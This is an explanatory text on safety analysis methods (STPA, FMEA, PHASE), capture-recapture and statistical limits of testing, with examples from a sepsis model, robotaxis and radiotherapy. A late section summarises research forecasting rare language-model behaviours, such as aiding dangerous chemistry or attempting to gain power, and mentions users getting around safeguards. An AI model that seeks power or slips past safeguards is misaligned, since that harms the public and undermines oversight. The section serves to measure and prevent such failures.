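In the last step, analysts work out why each unsafe control action might happen. They consider physical failures, bad decision rules, unsafe commands from another controller and wrong process models. If a process model is wrong, they trace the feedback behind it, which may be false, late, misread or missing.

For example, the mute stays on after the patient gets worse because the software has a timer but no rule for ending a mute early. The data team left the rule out because it assumed that a patient who looks well will stay well for four hours. The team was also under pressure to meet management's target for false alerts, and nobody had told it about patients who deteriorated during a mute.

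The screen shows the doctor "no active alert" both for a patient with a low score and for one with a high score whose alert has been muted. The doctor has mostly seen that label on low-scoring patients, and so has come to read it as "probably fine".

The analysts also look for correct commands that nobody carries out. For example, a doctor may order antibiotics in time, but the order goes to the patient's previous ward.

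Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing these scenarios to lists of single causes, such as "timer too long" or "unclear screen". The result would be much like an FMEA, and the analysts could miss how the causes combine. Here, a shorter timer would help, but the doctor would still misread the screen until the timer ran out.

### Two requirements and how to check them

The scenarios lead to requirements that the hospital can check. (The numbers are invented.)

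One requirement is that a mute ends when the patient's score rises 10 points above its level when the alert was muted. The data team can test this on a copy of the software. A tester mutes the alert for an invented patient at a score of 55 and raises the score to 75 an hour later, and the alert must return within a minute. In a second run, the score drifts between 52 and 60, and the alert must stay off. The second run is needed because software that ignores mutes could pass the first.

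This requirement relies on the score, so it would do little for a muted chemotherapy patient whose score barely moves. The hospital could also require nurses to re-examine every muted patient within two hours. A software test cannot establish whether busy nurses will manage this, so the hospital needs a monitoring signal, such as the share of muted patients with no new vital signs on the chart after two hours. If the share rises from 3 to 12 per cent on night shifts, management can add staff before anyone comes to harm. Safety engineers call such a signal a leading indicator.

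### PHASE

Most published guidance on STPA concerns aircraft, power stations and similar systems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They split each system into three parts, mostly stages of development and use, and analysed each part separately.

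One of the systems closely resembles the model on the ward. A hospital in the Netherlands was developing a linear regression model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. The model ran in "shadow mode", so clinicians did not act on its output. The analysis identified 33 unsafe control actions, of which 9 were in data collection, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use. One hazard was a training set with measurements that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This is the lactate problem from the hospital's FMEA, so the two methods can evidently reveal the same weakness.

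The second system, from Canada, was designed to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without anyone approving each dose. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The analysts listed 17 unsafe control actions for the device itself, all of them functional, such as too large a dose or a wrong glucose reading. Their diagram showed a glucose sensor reporting to the software but no direct route from the patient to the software or the pump.

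The third case was a text-to-image model that artists use for storyboards. The analysts included loss of creativity and diversity among the losses to prevent, and they found 47 unsafe control actions. Some came from how the company divided its work. For example, the team that tuned the image model received no feedback from the filter that screened the model's pictures.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA's four steps suit AI systems but need some changes:

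- **Losses and boundaries:** Analysts include social harms such as lost privacy. They draw boundaries around the work of building and using a model, because developers can choose the data but have limited control over what the model learns from them.
- **Control structure:** A component can change roles. The babies' sepsis model sits below the doctor in the diagram if the doctor may ignore it, and above if the hospital requires its use.
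- **Unsafe control actions:** The four categories stay the same, but whether an action is unsafe often depends on the social setting more than on exact timing.
- **Loss scenarios:** Analysts add cases in which retraining, an update or a wider use outpaces the existing safeguards.

Earlier work already covers some of this. Leveson and Thomas let analysts include any loss that stakeholders care about, such as lost reputation or leaked information. They also list decision rules that become inadequate over time, and *Engineering a Safer World* has a section on how controls degrade. The changing role of the model is probably the most useful addition, because a hospital can turn the model's advice into a command with a single memo, without changing the software.

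Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE. Analysts can find hazards that arise from the whole system, such as a doctor overtrusting a model that passed its accuracy test. They consider social causes and harms. They can trace a harm to whoever could have prevented it, for example by tracing a wrong diagnosis to the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the alert, or some combination. And they can update the analysis as the system changes.

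The case studies contain plenty of examples of the first three benefits. The fourth is mostly a prediction, because the babies' model was not yet guiding care, the insulin system was still at the research stage, and nobody followed either one through a change in real use.

### What proponents' own case studies can show

PHASE's lead author carried out the analyses, wrote the guideline from them and identified the benefits by reflecting on the process, with comments from the co-authors. Such a study can show that the method can be applied to an AI system and where the instructions are confusing. The examples are also useful on their own, because a hospital with a sepsis model could check its own data for the problems on the Dutch list right away.

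The analysis cannot establish that other analysts would find the same hazards, that a different method would have missed them, or that the finished systems harm fewer people. The researchers compared their results with published research and consulted experts. But finding hazards already in the literature does not show that the method discovers new ones, and hazards missing from the literature may not be real. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), where the text-to-image analysis first appeared, acknowledges that full validation is hard because the predicted failures have not happened yet.

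The same caution applies to claims by STPA's creators. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the same causes and many more. But Sulaman (2017) reports similar results from FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system for cars.

### Objections and replies

The lead analyst of the text-to-image system spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each of its three parts, not counting eight interviews with developers and three workshops with artists, and the lists were still incomplete. Leveson and Thomas say, without giving figures, that STPA has taken much less time and money than traditional methods, and that a rough analysis at the start of a project prevents expensive redesign later. In the text-to-image study, an FMEA of one part also took 10 to 12 hours, which suggests that the two methods took about the same time there.

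Results can be "drastically different" depending on where analysts draw the boundary of the system, according to the text-to-image paper. If the hospital analyses only the software, it will miss the doctor who misreads the screen, and if it leaves out the laboratory, it may miss the change of units. To keep its diagram of clinical use simple, even the Dutch analysis left out nurses and parents, although nurses may be the first to see an alert.

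Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, because they can change those things. Rismani and colleagues add that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, can compare their lists. Both suggestions help, but control is often divided. If a company supplies the sepsis software and the hospital decides how nurses use it, each may draw a sensible boundary that leaves the muted alert for the other to analyse.

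STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the hospital cannot use it to work out whether a muted patient will deteriorate once a week or once in ten years. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength. They argue that nobody can know such probabilities before the design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software, and that people are bad at estimating rare events. They report that teams on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when STPA identified reasonable ways for them to happen.

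This is a good reason not to invent numbers at the design stage, but it is less convincing once a system is in use and keeps records. If nurses mute alerts 2,000 times a year and 6 patients develop sepsis while their alerts are muted, the hospital has a rate of 3 cases per 1,000 mutes. It would make sense to use that rate when deciding how urgently to change the timer.

**Long lists without ranking.** The PHASE guideline says that analysts can easily find two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action. At that rate, they would find between 66 and 165 scenarios for the 33 unsafe control actions in the babies' sepsis model, with no equivalent of a risk priority number to rank them. Leveson and Thomas reply that every scenario traces back to a loss, so a team that ranks its losses has also ranked its scenarios.

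Ranking unsafe control actions by loss works when the losses differ in severity, as they do for a system that could either kill someone or annoy a customer. It works badly in a hospital. In the Dutch analysis of clinical use, all three hazards can lead to a baby's death, so all 12 unsafe control actions would tie for first. The staff would have to choose among them on other grounds, such as how often each situation arises or how many scenarios a single fix would prevent.

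## What probability theory says about testing for failures

The hospital could estimate how often a muted alert goes wrong because it had six cases to count. Developers may have no cases to count before a release, and may still have none of the most serious harms long afterwards. They can use probability theory to work out how much evidence of safety a record with no failures provides and how many tests they need to find a failure.

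### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital tests its sepsis model on the records of 300 septic patients, and the model catches every one. The true miss rate is probably still above zero. If the model misses each patient independently with probability p, the chance of a clean run of n patients is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the model would get through 300 patients without a miss only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the hospital can fairly safely rule that rate out. With a rate of 0.1 per cent it would do so 74 per cent of the time, so that rate remains quite possible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

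n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. With no failures in 300 patients, the upper limit is about 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the method, not this particular model. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent or more, a clean run would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this model's miss rate is below 1 per cent also depends on what the hospital knew before the test.

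The calculation still works with a few failures, but the limit rises to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. One failure among the 300 patients would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

### Deaths per mile

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the best-known application of this reasoning to driverless cars. It estimates how far they would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

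That figure is a lower bound, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for cars that sometimes fail.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
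| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. All the figures generously assume that the human rate is known exactly. People fail to report many crashes, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 in two decades, so the benchmark changes during testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they put cars on sale.

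When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The head of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said the total had passed 300 million by late October (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). Tesla announced 10 million in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a supervisor.

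One fleet has therefore driven further than the smallest mileage figure for deaths, but that distance is sufficient proof only if the fleet has had no deaths. Over 300 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would have about 3.3 deaths on average. By chance, they would have none about 4 per cent of the time, and none or one about 16 per cent of the time. After a single death, the fleet would therefore need about 435 million miles.

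Injuries, unlike deaths, are common enough for a statistical comparison. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 against an expected 58. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. But the category combines deaths with serious injuries, so this result does not establish whether deaths alone are less frequent.

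Kalra and Paddock were largely right about testing before release. Waymo accumulated most of this distance by carrying passengers, and it describes the crash figures as a check after the fact. It uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready, including a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Failure rates too low to test

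Safety engineers had met the same problem in aircraft, where designers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody could show by testing that software meets this target. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

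They also rejected a popular workaround in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But showing that the failures are independent to that degree takes as much testing as testing the original claim would. This is the same difficulty as with the nurse and the sepsis model, but at a much lower failure rate.

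In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, approached the question from the other side and asked what a clean record says about the future. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally likely, the chance of another t hours without failure after T clean hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

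When t equals T, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000. That is far less reliable than one failure in a billion.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so engineers already have some confidence in the car before test miles add to it. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or exactly as dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of this is 90 per cent if the car is safer and 34 per cent if it is not. An engineer who was 50 per cent sure that the car was safer should now be 73 per cent sure, and one who was 90 per cent sure should now be 96 per cent sure.

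The second engineer had most of that confidence before the first mile. The message also concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on people's prior confidence. A careful hazard analysis is one legitimate source of such confidence, but it is hard to say why it should justify 90 per cent rather than 70.

### What naming a hazard is worth

Testing is much more powerful when testers know what to look for. Suppose 1 in 10,000 septic patients takes a new heart drug that hides the racing pulse of an infection, and the model misses sepsis in 20 per cent of those patients. The chance that a test on a randomly chosen septic patient reveals this problem is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000.

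If the hospital tests 10,000 patients at random, the chance of seeing at least one such miss is:

1 − (1 − 0.00002)^10,000 ≈ 18%

So four times out of five, a test that sounds enormous shows nothing. If somebody has thought of the drug, the hospital can instead test 50 septic patients who take it. The chance of at least one miss is then:

1 − 0.8^50 ≈ 99.999%

| | Random tests | Tests aimed at the drug |
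|---|---|---|
| Chance that one test reveals the problem | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that 50 tests reveal it | 0.1% | 99.999% |
| Tests needed for a 95% chance | About 150,000 | 14 |

Random testing needs roughly 10,000 times as many tests as testing the named condition directly, because only about one case in 10,000 meets that condition. This factor depends little on how badly the model performs. Naming a common condition reduces the number of tests much less, since random tests will already include plenty of cases that meet it.

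Targeted testing also gives a tighter limit on the miss rate when no failures appear. If the model catches all 50 patients on the drug, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such patients below 6 per cent. Since only 1 in 10,000 septic patients is on the drug, it can account for at most about 6 misses per million septic patients. Reaching the same limit with random tests would take 500,000 patients.

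Test cases may be hard to find. The hospital would have to search about 500,000 sepsis records to find 50 real patients on the drug. It could ask other hospitals for cases, or take ordinary records and lower the heart rate by hand or with a testing tool. Edited records are easy to make, but real patients on the drug may differ in other ways that the editor did not think of. The National Academies describe a similar gap between simulated training data and the real world.

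Learned models need targeted testing more than ordinary software does. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can become more accurate on common cases while becoming less accurate on rare ones. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and checking that the system reaches the required performance in each. Unlike an overall error rate, a result for one scenario also stays useful when the mix of patients changes. If the share of septic patients taking the drug changes to 1 in 500, the hospital can work out that the drug now causes a miss in 1 of 2,500 cases.

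### Failures nobody has named

Fifty perfect results for the heart drug give the hospital no information about patients with pacemakers. The model's total miss rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's frequency times the model's miss rate in that condition. A test aimed at one condition measures only one term of this sum, so the other terms could still have any value.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 septic patients has a pacemaker that keeps the pulse steady, and the model misses sepsis in half of these patients. That causes 25 times as many misses as the drug, and no number of tests on the drug will reveal it. Ten thousand random tests would reveal it more than 99 per cent of the time, even if nobody on the team had thought of pacemakers. A hospital needs both random tests and tests for specific failures, because random tests are poor at finding any particular rare failure but cover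 all the conditions of ordinary use in proportion to how often they occur.

There is a way to estimate how much remains unnamed. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. Suppose the hospital collects 200 failures from ordinary use and sorts them by kind, and 30 of the kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is:

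P(new kind) ≈ kinds seen once / all failures seen = 30 / 200 = 15%

To see why, suppose that one of the 200 failures had arrived last. It would have been a new kind only if no other failure in the collection matched it, which is true of exactly 30 of the 200.

By the same estimate, if the team fixed every kind of failure in the hazard log, and every fix worked, it would remove about 85 per cent of the hospital's failures. The remaining 15 per cent would be of kinds that nobody has seen.

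The figure is a share of failures, not of patients, so if the 200 failures came from 100,000 patients, new kinds of failure affect about 3 patients in 10,000. It does not show how many unseen kinds there are, or whether the next one will kill somebody. It also depends on how the team sorts failures into kinds. The estimate is zero if the team files every case under "missed sepsis", because no kind is then seen exactly once, and 100 per cent if it treats every patient as a separate kind.

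The failures must also come from ordinary use. If the team added 100 failures from its tests of the heart drug, the estimate would drop to 30/300, or 10 per cent, although the team had learned nothing about other conditions. And a missed case of sepsis that nobody ever recognises will not be in the collection at all. (Two teams that search separately can make another estimate, from how far their lists overlap.)

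The National Academies describe a deeper version of the problem in software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test it by holding back some unusual cases and seeing whether it flags them. The result holds only if the known cases resemble the ones that will come up in use, which engineers cannot check beforehand.

### When the assumptions fail

All these formulas assume independent trials. Suppose the sepsis model scores the same 100 patients every hour until it has produced 10,000 scores without an error. If the model tends to be right or wrong about a patient throughout the stay, those scores are equivalent to about 100 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the error rate. The limit would be 0.03 per cent if all 10,000 scores were independent.

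Identical software creates the same problem across machines. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Because the cars were running the same software in the same place, their errors probably had a single cause, whereas three human drivers might have made three separate mistakes.

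The conditions of use also have to stay the same. A member of the engineers' mailing list remarked that 100 cars could, in a year, drive the million miles needed for crashes. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) adds that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. To match conditions, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, its cities get little snow, and its benchmark leaves out freeways.

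Six days after the incident near Burlingame, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a car that had tried to get around police vehicles slowing the traffic. The company said that nobody was hurt and that there was no collision, so these events would not add to its injury figures. Those figures may be sound for city streets and still be a poor guide to safety in a closed freeway lane.

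The hardest assumption to meet is that the model does not change. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Taken strictly, the rule of three requires the count of cases to restart at zero with every update. If the hospital's model misses none of 300 septic patients a month, a year's record puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 0.08 per cent, provided the model stays the same. If the data team retrains it every month, the limit never falls below 1 per cent.

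Discarding the whole test record after a change is usually too harsh, because an update that corrects one unit conversion probably leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Retraining on new data offers no such assurance. Developers have to judge how much of the old record still counts after each change, and they should have to defend that judgement with new tests of the conditions they have named. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work that accounts mathematically for changes in the car or its use, though strong claims remain hard to prove with that approach too.

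### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Small failure rates matter more for language models because people use them so much. If a developer tests 100,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answers, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 100,000. At a billion prompts a day, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of failure from a small test, even one in which nothing went wrong. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmless answer a million times and a dangerous one the next time. The chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour is called its elicitation probability. For a specific answer, developers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, even if the answer never appears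 in the test.

The method extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the test, using the statistics of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The developer would learn from 1,000 prompts that a wider release is likely to go wrong.

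The forecasts did well in the paper's own experiments. They predicted behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and attempting to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had used to make the forecasts. They improve on the rule of three, which can only set an upper limit on the failure rate when testing has found no failures.

The paper is weaker evidence about forecasts for a public release. It leaves several improvements to later work, including margins of error, a check on whether each extreme-value curve fits, and trials with more natural prompts and a wider range of behaviours. Its forecasts also assume that past prompts are representative of future ones. If users discover a new way around a model's safeguards, the riskiest prompts will come from a population that the developer never sampled. The paper suggests continuing to measure the highest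 elicitation probability while people use the model, and updating the forecast as that probability rises. It also suggests searching deliberately for prompts that produce the behaviour, which depends on different assumptions about what users will do.

In either case, someone must first define the behaviour. A developer who forecasts how likely a model is to give instructions for making a poison will learn nothing about harms that nobody has defined.

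## Experiments with human analysts

Targeted tests help only with hazards that somebody has identified, so their usefulness depends on how well people identify hazards. Researchers have asked different analysts to assess the same system and compared their lists of hazards. They have also checked finished lists against incidents that staff reported. Most of these studies are small, and they concern hospitals, cars, trains and aircraft.

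### Comparing the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They recruited 21 students at the University of Stuttgart who knew something about software in machines but little about safety analysis, and divided them at random into three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: a controller for train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. For each task, a group had two hours of training and then up to two hours to agree on one list of safety requirements for the software. (A typical requirement might be that the doors stay shut while the train is moving.)

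| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Mean share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |
| Recall per hour | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Recall normally means the share of all real items that a search finds. Nobody had a complete list of the requirements, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number found with each method by the total found with all three. A requirement that every group missed therefore doesn't lower any method's recall. Suppose a system needs 200 requirements, and the groups find 60 of them, including 27 with STPA. STPA's recall would be 0.45 on this measure, although it found only 13.5 per cent of the requirements.

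The three mean recall figures add up to exactly 1. This can happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or if a requirement that two groups found was counted twice. The second explanation seems more likely, since the groups were analysing the same doors and brakes. Either way, 0.443 is STPA's share of all the entries, and a group could increase its share by splitting one requirement into two. The paper does not describe any check on whether each requirement was correct or necessary.

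Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient because they define efficiency as time alone, and STPA took longer. Recall divided by time, shown in the last row of the table, is highest for STPA, about 10 per cent above FMEA and 45 per cent above fault trees. This is a rough calculation from three lists per method, and chance could easily explain the lead over FMEA. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours on average, so they might have found more with extra time.

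The differences in recall were statistically significant, and STPA's lead counts in its favour. Its lead over FMEA in the types of requirement covered was smaller. The researchers also took some of those types from Leveson's list of control flaws, which may have favoured the method she invented. The experiment supports the claim that beginners write down more requirements with STPA, but it does not establish that they find more of the important ones.

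*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found less difference between the two methods. One researcher had already used STPA on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a car's driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond. A colleague applied FMEA to the same system without looking at those results. By their estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

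STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two STPA entries were each broad enough to cover two FMEA ones. That left 11 hazards that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, so there were 30 in all. (The paper's diagram gives 9 for STPA alone, because it subtracts 13 from both lists.)

In this experiment, FMEA found about as many software errors as STPA did, although some of STPA's supporters say that older methods cannot find them. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as signals that arrive late. Of the hazards that only one method found, two concerned interactions between components, and STPA found both. Neither analyst listed a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to the system's limited human input, but automatic braking stops when the driver presses the pedal, so a driver pressing too gently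 seems like an obvious hazard to list.

With one analyst per method, any difference in results could come from the analyst instead of the method. To separate the two, researchers need to know how much results vary when different analysts use the same method.

### Two teams with the same method

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues asked two teams to carry out separate FMEAs of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Too much of either drug can damage the kidneys, so staff must monitor its level in the blood. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust, and each included people from several professions.

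Both teams divided the process into the same five steps, from starting the drug to stopping it. Each team then listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, which suggests that people agree much more easily on how a process works than on how it can go wrong. The teams also scored failures very differently and so set different priorities. This problem adds to the flaws in the risk priority number itself.

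The overlap provides an estimate of how many failures exist in total. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch 50 fish, mark them and put them back. If 17 of the next 50 they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 34 per cent of all the fish in the lake. For the two teams:

total ≈ (first list × second list) / failures on both lists = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

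Together, the teams found 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), about 56 per cent of the estimated total. Each team alone found about 34 per cent. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a margin of error of roughly 40 failures either way.

The formula assumes that both teams were searching the same set of failures, that neither team's findings affected the other's, and that every failure was equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose there are 260 failures. Sixty are fairly obvious, and each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other 200 are obscure, and the chance is 10 per cent. On average, each team would list 30 obvious failures and 20 obscure ones, for a total of 50. The two lists would share 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 obvious failures and 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 obscure ones, for a total of 17. The lists would look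 just like the real ones, but the estimate of 147 would be far too low, and the teams would have found only 32 per cent of the failures between them.

Shared training has a similar effect, because it leads teams to find the same failures and overlook the same ones. Other errors push the estimate up. A researcher may miss that two differently worded entries describe the same failure, or a failure may exist in only one of the hospitals. On balance the estimate is probably too low, which would mean the teams found less than 56 per cent.

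### Different methods and a shared diagram

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar study in a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members used a hospital version of FMEA for about six hours. Five others, with the same mix of jobs, spent two hours on SWIFT, the "structured what-if technique", in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step of the process went wrong.

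The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the SWIFT group 61, and fewer than half of the risks on each list matched a risk on the other. The FMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it chose for further analysis. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and 7, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that there were about 190 risks in total. The estimate depended on what counted as a match, and two researchers who compared the lists independently agreed only moderately at first. The team counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full matches would have lowered the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would have raised it to about 260.

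| Process or system | Lengths of the two lists | Found by both | Different items found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, two FMEA teams | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 56% |
| Warfarin service, FMEA and SWIFT | 72 and 61 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 | 58% |
| Collision avoidance, FMEA and STPA | 21 and 22 | 11 to 13 | 30 | 36 to 42 | 71 to 84% |

The two analysts of the collision avoidance system overlapped the most, perhaps because they worked from a diagram of a fairly simple machine. A hospital process involves more people and has less clear boundaries. The sepsis system also has a diagram, but much of the risk comes from the ward around the system.

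The warfarin study also provides direct evidence that such estimates can be too low. Both groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only tasks under the service's own control, and capture-recapture cannot count risks that both groups missed because of the diagram they shared. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

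Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and recording issues that seem out of scope, so the team can later reconsider where it drew the boundary. For the sepsis model, two teams could work separately and draw their own diagrams before comparing lists. This would take more staff time, but the hospital would get a longer list and some idea of what was still missing.

### Lists and recorded incidents

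Analysts who agree with each other can still be wrong about what happens on the ward. In their 2012 follow-up, Shebl and colleagues compared the failures the two teams had listed with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Twenty-two reports concerned the same use of the two antibiotics, and 13 of these involved failures of a kind the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved the wrong route, such as a prescription to give a drug by mouth instead of into a vein.

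Omitted doses were the most frequently reported failure, and neither team had listed them. The reports dated from before the teams met, so a search of the hospitals' own database would have revealed the gap. The researchers invited 56 other staff members to review the results, but only three replied. One of them, a senior doctor, pointed out that the teams had missed failures in checking for allergies and in recording a patient's weight and age.

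The figure of 59 per cent is imprecise because it is based on only 22 incidents, but studies of radiotherapy have found something similar. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) compared an FMEA of lung cancer treatment with 38 incidents at their English hospital and found that the analysis had not predicted 13 of them. They cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents. Across the three studies, the analyses missed 35 of 93 incidents, or 38 per cent. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites another radiotherapy study, in which 42 per cent were missed.

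Of the 13 missed incidents in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scans that staff should have taken but did not. The team had mostly discussed people doing something wrong and had paid less attention to people doing nothing or acting too late. Omitted doses fit the same pattern. A team analysing the sepsis model could make the same mistake by listing a wrong laboratory value but not a blood test that nobody took.

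As a simple remedy, Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest asking what ensures that each step happens at all. STPA already prompts analysts to consider missing or late commands. It might therefore do better on such incidents, but none of these studies tested that.

The gaps may be less alarming than they look from the percentages. None of the 38 radiotherapy incidents harmed a patient, and most of those the FMEA missed were minor. Incident reports are also a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which staff reported only 1 per cent of prescribing errors. At that rate, a failure that happens once a month would occur 36 times in three years, and the database would probably contain no report of it. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they identified to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents thought them likely to recur about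 once a year, and either group could be right.

Still, incidents and analyses are useful checks on each other. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, set up a routine comparison by linking a hospital's incident reporting system to a database of 23 failure modes from an earlier analysis. The hospital could then use staff reports to find failure modes the analysis had missed and to better estimate how often the known ones occur.

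### Finding the time

In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) introduced FMEA to the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics over six months but completed only 8 analyses. Of the other 11, seven did not go ahead because the participants lacked time, three because the person in charge thought an analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit was interested but had no suitable process.

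The completed analyses were short. Teams of three to six people met for an average of three hours, so each analysis took about 13 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis took 29.5 hours, nearly half of them spent by one person preparing the first list, and they cite a radiosurgery analysis that took 258 hours. The Finnish teams found 59 failure modes, or about seven per process, which the researchers acknowledge is fewer than in earlier studies. Small teams and short meetings may be part of the reason.

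The teams planned 52 corrective actions, such as having an expert user on every shift during the introduction of a new electronic patient record. Seven of the eight analyses concerned a new process or a recent change to an existing one, which is encouraging because changes often bring new hazards.

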